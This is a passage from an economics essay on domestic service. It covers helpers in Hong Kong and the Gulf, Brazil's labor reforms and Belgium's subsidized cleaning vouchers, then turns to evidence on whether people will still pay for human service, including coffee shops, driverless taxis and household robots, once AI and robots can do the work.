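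Employers do not have to be rich. A family generally needs an income of HK$15,000 a month to hire a helper, which is less than three times the helper's minimum wage. A family at that threshold would spend more than a third of its income on her, so it would usually need a good reason to hire her, such as allowing a second adult to earn a salary.

### What cheap help did for mothers' jobs

Cortés and Pan (2013), in *Outsourcing Household Production*, studied whether helpers enabled more mothers in Hong Kong to take paid work. They compared Hong Kong with Taiwan, which admitted foreign helpers much later and on stricter terms. Simply comparing families with and without helpers would be misleading, because women who already have good jobs are more likely to hire one.

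They compared the employment gap between mothers of young children and mothers of older ones in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Young children need constant care, so cheap live-in help should matter most to their mothers. If helpers enabled mothers to work, the gap should have narrowed more in Hong Kong than in Taiwan as helpers became common. Comparing the two groups of mothers removes the effects of changes that affected all mothers in a place, such as a strong job market, and comparing Hong Kong with Taiwan removes the effects of changes that the two economies shared.

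Helpers raised the labor force participation of mothers with a young child by 10 to 14 percentage points relative to mothers whose children were older. This estimate could understate the effect, since some mothers of older children also went to work because they had a helper. It could be too high if something such as better nursery schools helped mothers of young children to work in Hong Kong but not in Taiwan.

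Cortés and Pan also used differences in what a helper cost different families to estimate that families gained, on average, at least US$130 a month beyond what they paid. *Foreign Domestic Helpers Hiring and Women's Labor Supply in Hong Kong*, a later survey-based study by He and Wu, likewise found that married women with helpers did more paid work, and that they did a smaller share of the housework, with large differences between social groups.

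The wider economy may gain too. *The Globalization of Household Production* (2016) estimates that a program like Hong Kong's could benefit a country's existing residents as much as a 2% rise in income. Skilled women would take paid work and pay taxes on it, and the larger supply of skilled workers could raise the wages of less skilled ones. This estimate depends on the assumptions of a calibrated model. The paper also warns that societies that normally grant citizenship to long-term residents may find such a program unethical.

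All of these gains depend on mothers having better-paid work to do. A Hong Kong accountant hires a helper because an hour of accounting pays for many hours of childcare. If a machine did the accounting, she would lose that reason to hire a helper, and perhaps the income to pay one. Demand for helpers is therefore more exposed to AI in Hong Kong than in the Gulf, where oil income would still pay for servants.

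### Why other countries could not simply copy them

The Gulf states and Hong Kong show that mass personal service can exist in rich, modern places with washing machines and restaurants. But service there relies on wages that are attractive only compared with what the workers could earn in poorer countries.

By a rough calculation, nearly three-quarters of servant jobs in Hong Kong would disappear if households had to hire citizens. The calculation assumes that citizens would work ten hours a day for 26 days a month, bring their own food and get only the general minimum wage. Each would then cost HK$11,206 a month, compared with HK$6,456 for a foreign helper including the food allowance. The calculation also uses Stigler's tentative estimate from 1940 of how strongly American employers responded to wages. About 40 servants per 1,000 households would remain, close to the American level of 1950.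 An estimate that old cannot be reliable for a change this large, and many citizens would refuse the job at the minimum wage, which would leave even fewer servants.

Scale is another obstacle. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait make up about 0.3% of the world's population, but households in the two countries employ around 6% of its domestic workers. Rich countries have about 1.4 billion people. To match Kuwait's ratio of one domestic worker for every two citizens, they would need 700 million domestic workers, almost nine times the number in the world today. Even Hong Kong's ratio would require about 70 million. Wages would rise long before rich countries recruited that many.

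AI could make foreign servants cheaper or scarcer. If machines replaced workers in the factories and call centers of poorer countries while the profits went to owners elsewhere, more people would apply for domestic jobs in Riyadh and Hong Kong and would accept less pay. If poorer countries received a good share of the income from machines, a woman in Nepal might have as little need to work as a servant abroad as a Kuwaiti government clerk has now.

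## Brazil and Belgium: how law and subsidy change household service

About one household in five pays for domestic help in both Brazil and Belgium, although Brazil is among the world's most unequal large countries and Belgium is among the most equal. Unlike the Gulf states and Hong Kong, neither country uses visas to tie domestic workers to one employer. Brazil's domestic workers are mostly citizens, who can vote for better laws and look for other jobs. Brazilian families pay the whole cost of their help, while the Belgian government covers about two-thirds of the cost for families there.

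### Brazil: mothers in service, daughters in shops

Brazil had 5.6 million domestic workers at the end of 2025, 92% of them women, according to DIEESE, a research institute run by the country's trade unions. The country has just under 80 million households, so it has about 70 domestic workers per 1,000 households, more than the United States had in 1940 and three-quarters of the US level in 1900. Under 1% of Brazil's domestic workers lived in their employers' homes in 2018, according to *Os desafios do passado no trabalho doméstico do século XXI* (Pinheiro, Lira and colleagues, 2019).

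The table uses their figures for 2018, DIEESE's for 2025, and those in *Tendências do trabalho doméstico remunerado no Brasil sob um contexto de crises* (Vieceli and Horn, 2025) for the other years. A formal contract means the employer has registered the job on the worker's official work card. Day workers work in several homes, or in one home for only a day or two a week. The first two rows come from an older survey and are not strictly comparable with the rest.

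| Year | Domestic workers | Share of employed women | With a formal contract | Day workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | – | 16.1% | – | – |
| 2001 | – | 18.0% | – | – |
| 2013 | 5.85 million | 14.2% | 31% | 38% |
| 2018 | about 6.2 million | 14.6% | 29% | 44% |
| 2022 | 5.80 million | 12.5% | 25% | 44% |
| 2025 | 5.6 million | 12% or less | 24% | 47% |

The last figure for women's employment is an estimate. The 2022 data imply that about 42 million Brazilian women had jobs. The 5.1 million women in domestic work in 2025 would be 12% of that number, but employment has grown since 2022, so the actual share is probably lower.

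Inequality helps to explain why so many families can afford help. In 2018 the families that hired domestic workers had 3.4 times the income of those that did not. Mexico, another unequal Latin American country, shows how inequality raises the wage ratio. In *Maids* (2023), the economist Paul Segal describes an academic there who paid a full-time maid about 20% of his take-home salary. Segal had a similar job in Britain, where a maid would have cost him a little over 40%. The wage ratio was therefore about five for the Mexican academic and less than two and a half for Segal. The maid in Mexico still earned more than nearly 90% of the country's workers.

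Domestic service in Brazil peaked as a share of women's jobs around 2001, long before the country changed its laws, although the number of domestic workers rose by 77% between 1992 and 2009. Between 1996 and 2013, the real hourly pay of domestic workers with a regular monthly job rose by 38% to 155%, depending on the city, generally faster than other workers' pay. As with American servants in the 1940s, the rise in pay suggests that women were finding better jobs.

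The workers' ages support this explanation. In Salvador, in the northeast, the share of domestic workers aged 16 to 24 fell from 39% in 1997 to 7% in 2013. In São Paulo it fell from 24% to 4%. Vieceli and Horn conclude that the daughters of domestic workers stayed at school longer and then took jobs in shops and other services as unemployment fell. Their mothers mostly stayed in domestic work. The average age of women in domestic work rose from 40 in 2013 to 44 in 2022.

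The change has been slower for Black women, a category that in Brazilian statistics includes women of mixed race. They made up 67% of women in domestic work in 2022, up from 64% in 2013. But the share of employed Black women who did domestic work also fell over that period, from 18.4% to 16.0%.

### What the reforms of 2013 and 2015 changed

Brazilian labor law excluded domestic workers for decades, as American law did. In Brazil, they gained the right to a registered contract and social security only in 1972. The 1988 constitution listed 34 rights for workers and gave domestic workers nine of them.

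In 2013 Brazil's Congress amended the constitution to give domestic workers nearly the same rights as other employees. An eight-hour day and overtime pay took effect at once. The other new rights did not take effect until a 2015 law, which also set overtime at 50% above the normal rate and added 20% for night work. The law required employers to record hours and pay into a severance fund, an account in the worker's name that she can use if the family dismisses her without cause.

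Most of the additional charges go to the severance fund. Pereira and Souza (2021), in *Impactos da Lei Complementar nº 150 sobre o emprego de trabalhadoras domésticas*, list the employer's charges before and after the law. Before it, a family that paid a registered worker 1,000 reais a month owed another 120 reais in social security. Afterward, the family owed 80 reais in social security, 8 for accident insurance, 80 for the severance fund and 32 toward compensation for dismissal. The total cost rose from 1,120 to 1,200 reais, about 7%, not counting overtime.

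Domestic workers still have weaker rights than other employees. They can draw unemployment benefit for at most three months, while other employees can draw it for up to five. Labor inspectors must make an appointment before visiting a home. Above all, the law covers only people who work for the same household more than two days a week. A family that replaces a five-day maid with a cleaner who comes on Tuesdays and Fridays owes none of these charges and does not risk the 3,000-real fine that a 2017 reform introduced for employing an unregistered worker.

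### Did the jobs disappear?

The total number of jobs did not fall after the law. DIEESE's *O trabalho doméstico 10 anos após a PEC das Domésticas* (2023) reports 5.8 million domestic workers at the end of 2013 and 6.2 million at the end of 2019. But the shares in the table, applied to the totals, show that Brazil lost about 700,000 monthly jobs between 2013 and 2025 and gained about 440,000 day workers. The number of registered workers fell from roughly 1.8 million to 1.3 million. An official count for 2025, reported in Correio da Manhã's *Emprego doméstico formal tem 1,3 milhão de trabalhadores* (2026), is almost the same, at 1,302,792.

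The timing suggests that the law may have caused this, but the Brazilian economy was also changing in other ways. Several studies have tried to isolate the law's effects.

Costa, Barbosa and Hirata (2016), in *Efeitos da ampliação dos direitos trabalhistas sobre as condições de trabalho*, studied the first months after the amendment, when only the limits on hours and the overtime rule were in force. The share of monthly domestic workers with a contract rose by seven percentage points between September 2012 and September 2013. Some of this could have come from a strong economy, so they compared domestic workers with women of similar age, schooling and race in other service jobs. They attributed 2.7 points of the rise to the amendment. Monthly workers' working week shortened by half an hour, and their hourly pay did not change.

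Even the 2.7 points may overstate how many workers gained a contract, because the registered share would also rise if some unregistered maids became day workers or lost their jobs. IPC-IG's *Les effets de la réforme de la législation applicable aux travailleuses domestiques* raises this possibility, and Costa and colleagues found that domestic workers became slightly more likely to work by the day. *Effects of Labor Market Regulation for Underprivileged Workers* (2023) largely avoids the problem because it follows the same individuals from 2012 to 2016. It found a small reduction in hours and no effect on wages or on the chance of having a contract.

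Pereira and Souza reached a less favorable conclusion. They used surveys from 2012 to 2019 and adjusted for household income, the minimum wage and the women's age and schooling. After the law, a typical woman's chance of being a registered monthly domestic worker fell from 1.45% to 1.29%, and her chance of being an unregistered day worker rose from 1.33% to 1.55%. These changes are consistent with families avoiding the new charges.

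But the estimate probably overstates the law's effect. Pereira and Souza measure that effect as the difference between the periods before and after mid-2015, when Brazil was entering a deep recession. The same method implies that the law raised the share of all women who were unemployed by 2.5 percentage points. Only about 8% of the women in their sample did domestic work, so nearly a third of these workers would have had to lose their jobs to cause such a rise, yet their number hardly changed. Much of the measured effect must therefore come from the recession, which may also explain part of the shift from monthly to day work.

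The recession left families with less money, but it also pushed women who had lost other jobs back into cleaning, which is why the number of domestic workers stopped falling after 2014. Employers elsewhere in the private sector were also registering fewer of their workers after 2016. When the pandemic hit, Brazil lost 28% of its domestic jobs between March and August 2020, compared with 13% of all jobs. Domestic work had not fully recovered by 2022.

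Day work had also been growing since the 1990s, long before household employers had to pay into a severance fund. The cost of registering a worker may matter less than employers claim. *Impacto da redução dos encargos trabalhistas sobre a formalização das empregadas domésticas* (Theodoro and Scorzafave, 2011) found no clear increase in contracts after the government reduced that cost in 2006.

So the law probably sped up an existing move to day work, did little to raise pay and destroyed few jobs overall. The better job market before 2014 did more for domestic workers than their new rights did afterward. Between 2013 and 2022 their average real pay fell from 1,063 to 1,050 reais a month, and the share living in poverty rose in the years up to 2021. A day worker can leave a bad employer without losing all her income, but she has no paid holiday or severance fund.

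At the end of 2025, women in domestic work earned an average of 1,335 reais a month (about $250), 59% less than other employed women. Part of the gap comes from their short hours, an average of 30 to 32 a week in 2022. Brazil's job market is strong again. Unemployment was 5.1% in the three months to October 2026, matching the record low, according to O Dia's *Desemprego cai para 5,1% no trimestre encerrado em outubro* (2026). If the 2000s are a guide, this should draw more women out of domestic work and raise the pay of those who stay.

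### Belgium: an hour of cleaning for a third of its cost

People in more unequal American cities buy more household services, but household help is also common in Belgium, which has little inequality. Segal and Marion Lieutaud found that 22% of Belgian households pay for some domestic work, the highest share of any country in their data. Households at all income levels buy help, including about a tenth of the poorest 10%. Users buy no more than a few hours a week on average.

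Service vouchers are part of the explanation. A 2001 law created them, and Belgium's three regions now run the system. In Wallonia, the French-speaking south, a household signs up with an approved company and buys vouchers, each worth one hour of cleaning, ironing or similar work. Since July 2026 the first 175 vouchers in a year have cost €10.60 each, according to Trixxo, a company that employs voucher workers. The price rises to €11.60 for the next 225 and €12.60 for a further 100.

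After the cleaner has worked the hour, the company sends in the voucher. For the newest vouchers, the region pays the company €30.95, much more than the household paid, according to an official table (Région wallonne, 2026). The household also gets €0.90 back in tax on each of its first 150 vouchers, according to Région wallonne's guide for users. Each of those hours therefore costs the household €9.70 and the public €21.25, or 69% of the total.

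Brussels is slightly less generous. Trixxo's *Brussels Capital Region increases price of service vouchers* (2026) puts the price at €11.40 each for the first 300 vouchers and €14 for the next 200. Companies there receive €31.13 an hour, so the household pays 37% of the cost at the lower price.

A subsidy lets an employer pay less than a servant costs, so help can become more affordable without a higher wage ratio. A Walloon family that pays €9.70 for an hour worth €30.95 can afford about three times as many hours as it could without the voucher. Without the subsidy, the family's income would have to triple while cleaners' pay stayed the same for help to be as affordable. The voucher gives ordinary families some of the buying power that inequality gives rich ones, without cleaners having to become poorer.

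The company is the cleaner's legal employer. The scheme requires an employment contract, described in Janot's *Le régime des titres-services*, that makes her an employee even if she works in eight different homes. A Brazilian cleaner with the same eight customers would count as self-employed and would have to arrange her own social insurance.

### What the vouchers buy, and for whom

About 150,000 people, 98% of them women, work under the voucher scheme, according to CPCP (2024), a Belgian adult education organization. They make up a little over 3% of the workforce. Belgium has about 5.1 million households, so there are 29 voucher workers per 1,000 households, which matches the highest estimate for all domestic workers in the United States. Counting undeclared cleaners would raise the Belgian figure.

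The jobs are more secure than cleaning jobs in most countries, but they are hard on the body. CPCP reports that one worker in five ends up unable to work because of the job. It does not compare this with hospital cleaners or other manual workers, some of whom also have to stop early, so the harm may come from manual work in general rather than private housework in particular. One in five is still a high rate for a job that governments promote as decent work.

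Pay is the other main complaint. The roughly €31 has to cover the cleaner's wage, social contributions, sick pay and the company's own costs. When workers ask for more, companies say they cannot afford it and ask the regions to raise the price of the voucher, so the cleaners are in effect bargaining with the government. In May 2026 some cleaners protested in Brussels against tighter rules on extra funding for companies that hire and train disadvantaged people. *'Why scrap this?'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that they said the change threatened the livelihoods of more than 700 people. According to CPCP, demand kept growing after Brussels and Wallonia raised the voucher price by a euro.

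Well-educated women seem to be among the main winners. *Outsourcing housework and highly skilled women's labour force participation* compared employment trends before and after Belgium introduced the vouchers, and found that employment among highly skilled women rose in both the short and long run. Cortés and Pan found a similar effect among mothers in Hong Kong, but the Belgian cleaners go home at night and have the same labor rights as other employees. The subsidy also goes to retired couples and others who would not have taken a job anyway.

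The public cost per job is high. If a full-time cleaner works 1,500 voucher hours a year, Wallonia pays about €30,500 toward her job, before the tax relief. Some of the money comes back, because she pays taxes and might otherwise claim unemployment benefit, but how much depends mainly on what she would have done without the scheme. If she would have cleaned the same houses for undeclared cash, she now pays taxes and builds up a pension. If she would have worked in a supermarket, the government has paid a large sum to move her from one job to another.

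### Sweden's smaller subsidy

Sweden helps test whether good conditions require a scheme as expensive as Belgium's. Households there can deduct half the labor cost of cleaning and similar services from their tax, up to a yearly limit, and the company takes the deduction off the bill. Households pay a larger share of the price than in Belgium. People who owe little tax can't deduct much, so the poorest households have less to gain from the deduction than from a voucher that anyone can buy.

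Working conditions seem to depend more on who employs the cleaner than on the size of the subsidy. The OECD's *Bringing household services out of the shadows* explains that governments can influence who the employer is by how they design the subsidy, for example by accepting vouchers only for services from companies. It reports that conditions are generally better in Belgium, Finland and Sweden, where a company usually stands between the household and the worker. Companies make collective bargaining and safety rules easier to apply. A union can negotiate much more easily with one firm that employs 500 cleaners than with 3,000 families.

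### Similar numbers of customers, different jobs

| | Brazil | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Households that pay for domestic work | 19.5% (2018) | 22% |
| Domestic workers per 1,000 households | about 70 | about 29, vouchers only |
| Usual employer | The family, or nobody for day workers | An approved company |
| Workers with a formal contract | 24% | All voucher workers |
| Who pays | The family | The public, about two-thirds |

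Brazilian households that pay for help buy far more of it than Belgian ones do. If domestic workers in Brazil average 31 hours a week, each of these households gets about 11 hours, compared with a few in Belgium. In Brazil, help is concentrated in high-income families, some of which still have one woman working for them most of the week. Belgium spreads a smaller amount over families of all kinds, so few cleaners depend on a single household. Segal asks whether the Belgian arrangement could be an egalitarian form of domestic service, a question about dignity as well as pay.

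Public money could in principle support domestic service on the scale of 1900. Belgium would need about 480,000 full-time domestic workers to reach 94 per 1,000 households. Subsidizing them at the Walloon rate would cost nearly €15 billion a year, or a little over 2% of GDP, before deducting the taxes recovered. A government that could tax the profits of automated companies might find this affordable.

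It might also decide the money was better spent in other ways, such as giving each of those 480,000 people the €30,500 directly. Many would then have no reason to clean anyone's house. The vouchers would make sense only if voters wanted the cleaning itself or thought people were better off with a job. Good household machines would weaken the first reason. Without such a policy, an economy with few other jobs would probably look more like Brazil during its recession, when women returned to domestic work and their new legal rights did little to raise their pay.

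## Do people still pay for a human when a machine can do the job?

Brazilian and Belgian families hire cleaners partly because no machine can yet clean a whole house. The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why some paid work would remain even if machines could do every useful task better than people.

One reason people might still do work that machines can do is comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work for which they give up least. If Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football, because every hour of knitting would take an hour away from football. Similarly, the best use of a capable machine may be designing drugs, leaving people to do the ironing. This could keep servants in work, but Susskind points out that their wages might be too low to live on.

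People may also believe that a human ought to do certain jobs, however well a machine does them. This belief applies mostly to judges, soldiers and doctors who make life-or-death decisions, and hardly at all to cooks. It could affect care work if voters decided it was wrong to leave frail people to machines.

The preference for a human matters most in service work. Computers have long been better at chess than any human, but people still want to watch humans play. Susskind also distinguishes understanding another person's feelings, which machines can do well, from feeling something in response, which he thinks would require a conscious machine. Someone who is dying may want a companion who feels something in response. He warns that such preferences can change, since most people would accept a machine doctor if it were sufficiently better than a human one.

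### T-shirts, art prints and computer games

Most experiments on these preferences use objects, which are easier to sell in a laboratory than personal services. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, offered a custom T-shirt to 118 people in groups of four to eight. In some groups, a die roll barred between one and three members from bidding. Everyone else wrote down the most they would pay and bought the shirt if a randomly drawn price was no higher, which gave them no reason to understate what it was worth to them. The median bid was $5 in groups with barred members and $2.50 in the others.

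In auctions with another 274 people, randomly excluding some of them again raised bids, although having fewer rivals normally lowers bids. The average bid was only $1.41. People seem to enjoy having what others want and can't get, but the shirts were identical, so this pleasure does not require a human maker. A maid who works for one family offers this kind of exclusivity because nobody else can hire her for the same hours, but a yacht offers it too.

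Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work. People bid real money for art prints that differed in how much AI had supposedly contributed and in how many copies existed. *What will be scarce?* reports that exclusivity raised the value of human work by 44% and that of AI work by 21%.

Imas told Patel that the choice was between one copy and 500, and that for AI prints there was "no difference". That is hard to reconcile with the 21% figure, unless the figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that Mandel and Imas also found that even slight AI involvement greatly lowered bids, as if it had contaminated the work.

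Many other researchers have shown people the same work under different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews these studies. People generally like a painting less, and find it less beautiful and profound, when they believe AI made it. One study found this even among people who said they couldn't tell the difference. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar result for writing. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human.

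People's stated preference for human work often disappears when they have to spend money or effort. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told some that a human had written it and others that AI had. Those who thought it was AI's work rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it and would give up as much money or effort to finish it as the others. Abel and Johnson concluded that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are" (quoted in Porter, 2025, *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*).

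The largest of these market experiments had a similar result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, recruited 1,025 Americans to design computer games with an AI coding agent, to buy games, or to do both. An AI also designed games alone, with one attempt at each and no testing. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of a basic version, and 37 cents to play a human-designed one. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also sold for less than the AI's.

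Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game, and didn't tell others. Buyers valued the AI's games at 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when they did not know, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be chance. The buyers who were told had noticed the labels, because they later remembered them correctly for 93% of the games. Telling some of them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

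The results for art prints and games may not conflict. Every human game designer had used AI to write the code, so if even a little AI use removes the appeal of human work, buyers had no purely human game to prefer. People also played for about a minute and never met the designer, while the owner of a print can hang it on the wall and tell visitors about the artist. Personal service is more like the print, because the customer deals with the person who does the work. But none of these experiments involved a service, and no participant had to decide whether to spend thousands of dollars a year.

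### Attention and care

The evidence for a human preference is stronger when people want sympathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or AI. According to Hebrew University, people found the same words more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once. Participants also felt much less positive about a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

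Willingness to wait for a human's reply is better evidence of preference than ratings are, because waiting is a burden. But it doesn't show that people would pay, and a person who can wait two weeks for a reply is probably not in great distress. Someone who wants to talk at three in the morning may choose the chatbot.

Machines can also offset some of the human advantage by doing the job better. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which readers of therapy transcripts preferred the AI's words until they learned who had written what. They then rated the human text much higher, even for factual correctness, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Other research on written advice has found only limited evidence of a bias against AI. A lonely person with a good chatbot and no human alternative might therefore be fairly satisfied, which could reduce demand for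 paid companions.

People also appear less willing to delegate emotional support to AI than travel or household tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Average answers, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), were 2.40 for travel, 2.09 for running a household and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Nearly a third of answers about emotional support were "none", compared with about a tenth for travel.

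The household questions covered tasks like finding recipes and adjusting the heating, so they are a poor guide to whether people would prefer a human or a machine for physical chores such as scrubbing the bath. The sample was also young and familiar with AI, and no one had to act on their answers. One person offered $200,000 for a single automated task, though the median was $10.

Many respondents wanted a human to stay involved, but they often meant themselves. A typical request was for the AI to find an appointment and ask for approval before booking it. This keeps the customer in control but creates no jobs. Respondents trusted human workers somewhat more than AI agents (average ratings of 3.41 and 3.02 out of 5), but they trusted a human working with an AI just as much as a human alone. In an office or clinic, one person with good machines might therefore satisfy customers who now deal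 with several people.

### Coffee, restaurants and taxis

Imas's main example from ordinary business is Starbucks. A machine can make coffee without a barista, and for several years the company automated more of the work and cut staff to save money. By Imas's account, it is now hiring more baristas per store and removing some of the automation. The chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that ceramic mugs, better seats and handwritten notes on cups had persuaded more customers to stay.

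This is evidence that a company can automate too much, but it is weaker evidence for the value of human contact than Imas suggests. Two of Niccol's three examples are crockery and furniture. Extra baristas also shorten the queue and correct mistakes, which a better machine could do too. Customers never chose between the same coffee at two prices, one from a person and one from a machine, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from contact with the baristas.

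Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, makes a broader argument from jobs that machines could have replaced but didn't. He notes that the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, even though a tablet can take an order and a payment. People also still pay musicians to play, though recorded music has been available for more than a century. Ozimek attributes this to a demand for "the human touch" that grows with income.

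Some readers who replied to his essay on EIG's website were unconvinced. One pointed out that the number of musicians had grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population had grown more than four and a half times. The country therefore has a little over half as many musicians per person as it did then, despite being far richer. Another asked what had happened to musicians' pay. The number of jobs and their pay matter more than whether the occupation survived, because an economy in which most people live by service needs many jobs that pay enough to live on. A third reader objected that waiters have kept their jobs only because robots are not yet good enough to do them.

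A defender of the essay replied that richer people buy more live music at any given time, even though recordings reduced demand over the century. This is correct, and the same was true of servants. Richer American families employed more of them than poorer ones did, even while the number per family fell. The 1.9 million waiters amount to about 15 per 1,000 households, slightly fewer than all American domestic workers. If robots could wait tables and half the customers still wanted a human waiter, the occupation would survive, but nearly a million people would need other work.

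Taxis offer a more direct test, because passengers in several American cities can choose between a car with a driver and one without. Obi, an app that compares fares, found that in San Francisco in spring 2025 an average ride cost $20.43 in Waymo's driverless cars, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Waymo was then providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across its cities, so many passengers were paying extra to ride without a driver. By the end of the year the gap with Uber had narrowed to a little over $2, less than many passengers would tip a driver.

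Passengers may have chosen Waymo because they thought it was safer or because it was new, and some probably liked not having to talk to anyone. Whatever their reasons, few seem to value a driver's presence highly. A private chauffeur can also carry bags, wait outside and collect a child from school, but a household that only wants to get across town has little reason to employ one.

### Robots in the house

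Household robots are less developed than driverless cars. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The purchase price was about what the median American domestic worker earned in a year. At $25 an hour, $499 a month would pay for four to five hours of cleaning a week, so if the robot could do the work, its price would already be competitive with part-time help.

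1X's home robot mostly couldn't do chores on its own when Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it. A human operator controlled it remotely, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. 1X ruled out hot, heavy and sharp objects, which excludes most cooking. For chores the robot had not learned, owners could book a remote operator, who would see the home through its cameras. Robotics is advancing quickly, so these early limits don't show what robots will be able to do even a year later. Bathing an old person or watching a toddler will probably remain difficult for robots longer than loading dishes, because a mistake can injure someone.

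Remote operation also makes a new kind of domestic service possible. An operator in Kathmandu could use a robot to clean a kitchen in Riyadh without needing a visa, taking on recruitment debt or living in her employer's house, and so avoid the worst features of live-in work. Her employer would pay a wage set in a poorer country but would get little of the privacy that makes a machine attractive. If the robot learned from her movements, as such robots often do, her work would also help automate her job.

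### Which servants would people keep?

The case for paying a human is weakest in cleaning and driving. The customer wants a clean floor or a safe journey, and a stranger in the house can be a burden. Some people tidy up before the cleaner comes or feel awkward sitting down while she works. A cleaner may also see unpaid bills and overhear arguments. Machines with cameras raise privacy problems too. But after accounting for other attitudes in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, trust in the AI predicted how much people would delegate, and worry about privacy did not.

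Whether people prefer a human matters more in some countries than in others. Nearly all of Saudi Arabia's domestic workers are drivers, servants or cleaners. In the United States, about 85% of domestic workers look after children, old people or disabled people, which is the work people are most likely to want a human to do.

But even if clients want human care, machines could still replace some of an aide's hours. An aide may spend most of a visit cooking, washing clothes and helping the client to the bathroom. If a machine took over those tasks, the client might still want the aide to stay and talk for an hour, but not for six. Some people would be less embarrassed if a machine washed them. Often someone else pays for the care, and Medicaid officials or adult children may decide that a robot and a weekly visit are good enough, whatever the client prefers.

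Experiments provide little evidence about attendance, meaning the work of a butler at the door or a companion on a journey. The T-shirt experiments give some support to the idea that status service would outlast cleaning, but they measured private pleasure rather than display. The bidders had no guests to impress, and in later versions they were anonymous to one another.

The size of the preference matters as much as its direction. Suppose a human companion costs $25 an hour and a machine costs $5, and a buyer values the human's company 44% more than the machine's, the figure from the art prints. The extra value has to exceed the $20 difference in price, so the buyer will choose the human only if an hour with the machine is worth more than about $45 to them. A rich person might well value it that highly. Most people would choose the machine, even if they truthfully said in a survey that they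 preferred humans.

Imas told Patel that researchers should measure the preference for human service by offering customers a fully automated service and the same service with one human task left in, then finding out how much more they would pay for the second. Until someone does this for home care and childcare at realistic prices, the case for mass demand depends mostly on extrapolating from studies of prints and short messages.

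### Certifying human work

If buyers will pay more for human work, they need to know that they are getting it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, buyers thought an AI-designed game had a 59% chance of being designed by a human, and a human-designed game a 58% chance. McGurk and Khachaturov propose a system for certifying human work that would protect workers as well as buyers. Since most work will probably involve both people and AI, it would record who made the final judgment, who was legally responsible and who dealt with the customer. The human part would count only if it was part of what the customer was paying for. A therapist who listens to a patient and lets software write up the notes would qualify, but one who pastes in a chatbot's replies presumably would not.

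McGurk and Khachaturov warn that an employer could use the need for proof as an excuse to film people at work, so they want certificates that confirm a person's role without constant monitoring. They also want workers to be able to take their certificates with them, because a platform that controlled the certificates could keep most of the premium customers pay for human work, and workers who left it would lose their record. They add that care workers, many of them women and migrants on low pay, may be the least able to afford certification, although their work depends most on being done by a human. They also concede that the premium could be high for each worker and still support few jobs.

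Certification would help online tutors and therapists much more than servants. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research cared whether AI had helped with a message, and a patient typing to a therapist cannot tell without certification. A family can see that its nanny is human. She may need to prove that she is honest and good with children, but employers were already asking for references on those points long before machines could compete with her.

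## Would demand for human service keep wages up? The models of Imas and Trammell

Experiments can show that some buyers will pay extra for a human, but not whether enough will do so to keep wages up across an economy. Alex Imas and Phil Trammell have used economic theory to think about this question, and both believe that demand for human service could grow a great deal as machines improve. Imas expects this demand to keep labor a substantial part of the economy, while Trammell thinks labor's share of income will probably fall toward zero.

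### Imas's argument

Imas starts with farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, although Americans eat more. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things. Workers moved into factories and later into services. Economists call such shifts structural change.

Imas expects AI to make most goods cheaper, as tractors did with food. The same income would then buy more, so people would be richer in real terms. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on luxuries, and Imas thinks many of these will come from the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer is paying for. Jobs would then shift toward that sector.

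A second effect, Baumol's cost disease, would reinforce the first. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but it costs more relative to a shirt because machines have made shirts much cheaper. Imas sees the high price of human service as a solution because it is also somebody's income, though people usually see it as a problem because it makes schools and hospitals expensive.

The argument depends on relational services being luxuries. Imas argues that they are because people want what others want and cannot have. People stop wanting more food once they have enough, but someone who wants a better tutor than the neighbors' children have may never be satisfied. This explanation is the weakest step in the argument, because he tested it in experiments with T-shirts and art prints, not services.

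Imas claims that the labor share will not fall to zero and that workers will move into a relational sector large enough to matter. He does not claim that the share will rise or even hold steady. A lower share can still mean higher pay. For example, if national income grew tenfold while the labor share fell from 60% to 20%, workers' total pay would more than triple. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that rely on making commodities for export could lose those sales to machines, and their citizens would then have less to spend on one another's services.

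### What past growth shows

The main support for the first part of the argument comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They studied how workers moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. As these countries grew, incomes rose and some goods became cheaper relative to others. They estimated how much each change contributed to these shifts. Rising incomes accounted for over 73% of the shifts within countries that their model predicted. Imas puts the figure at over 75%.

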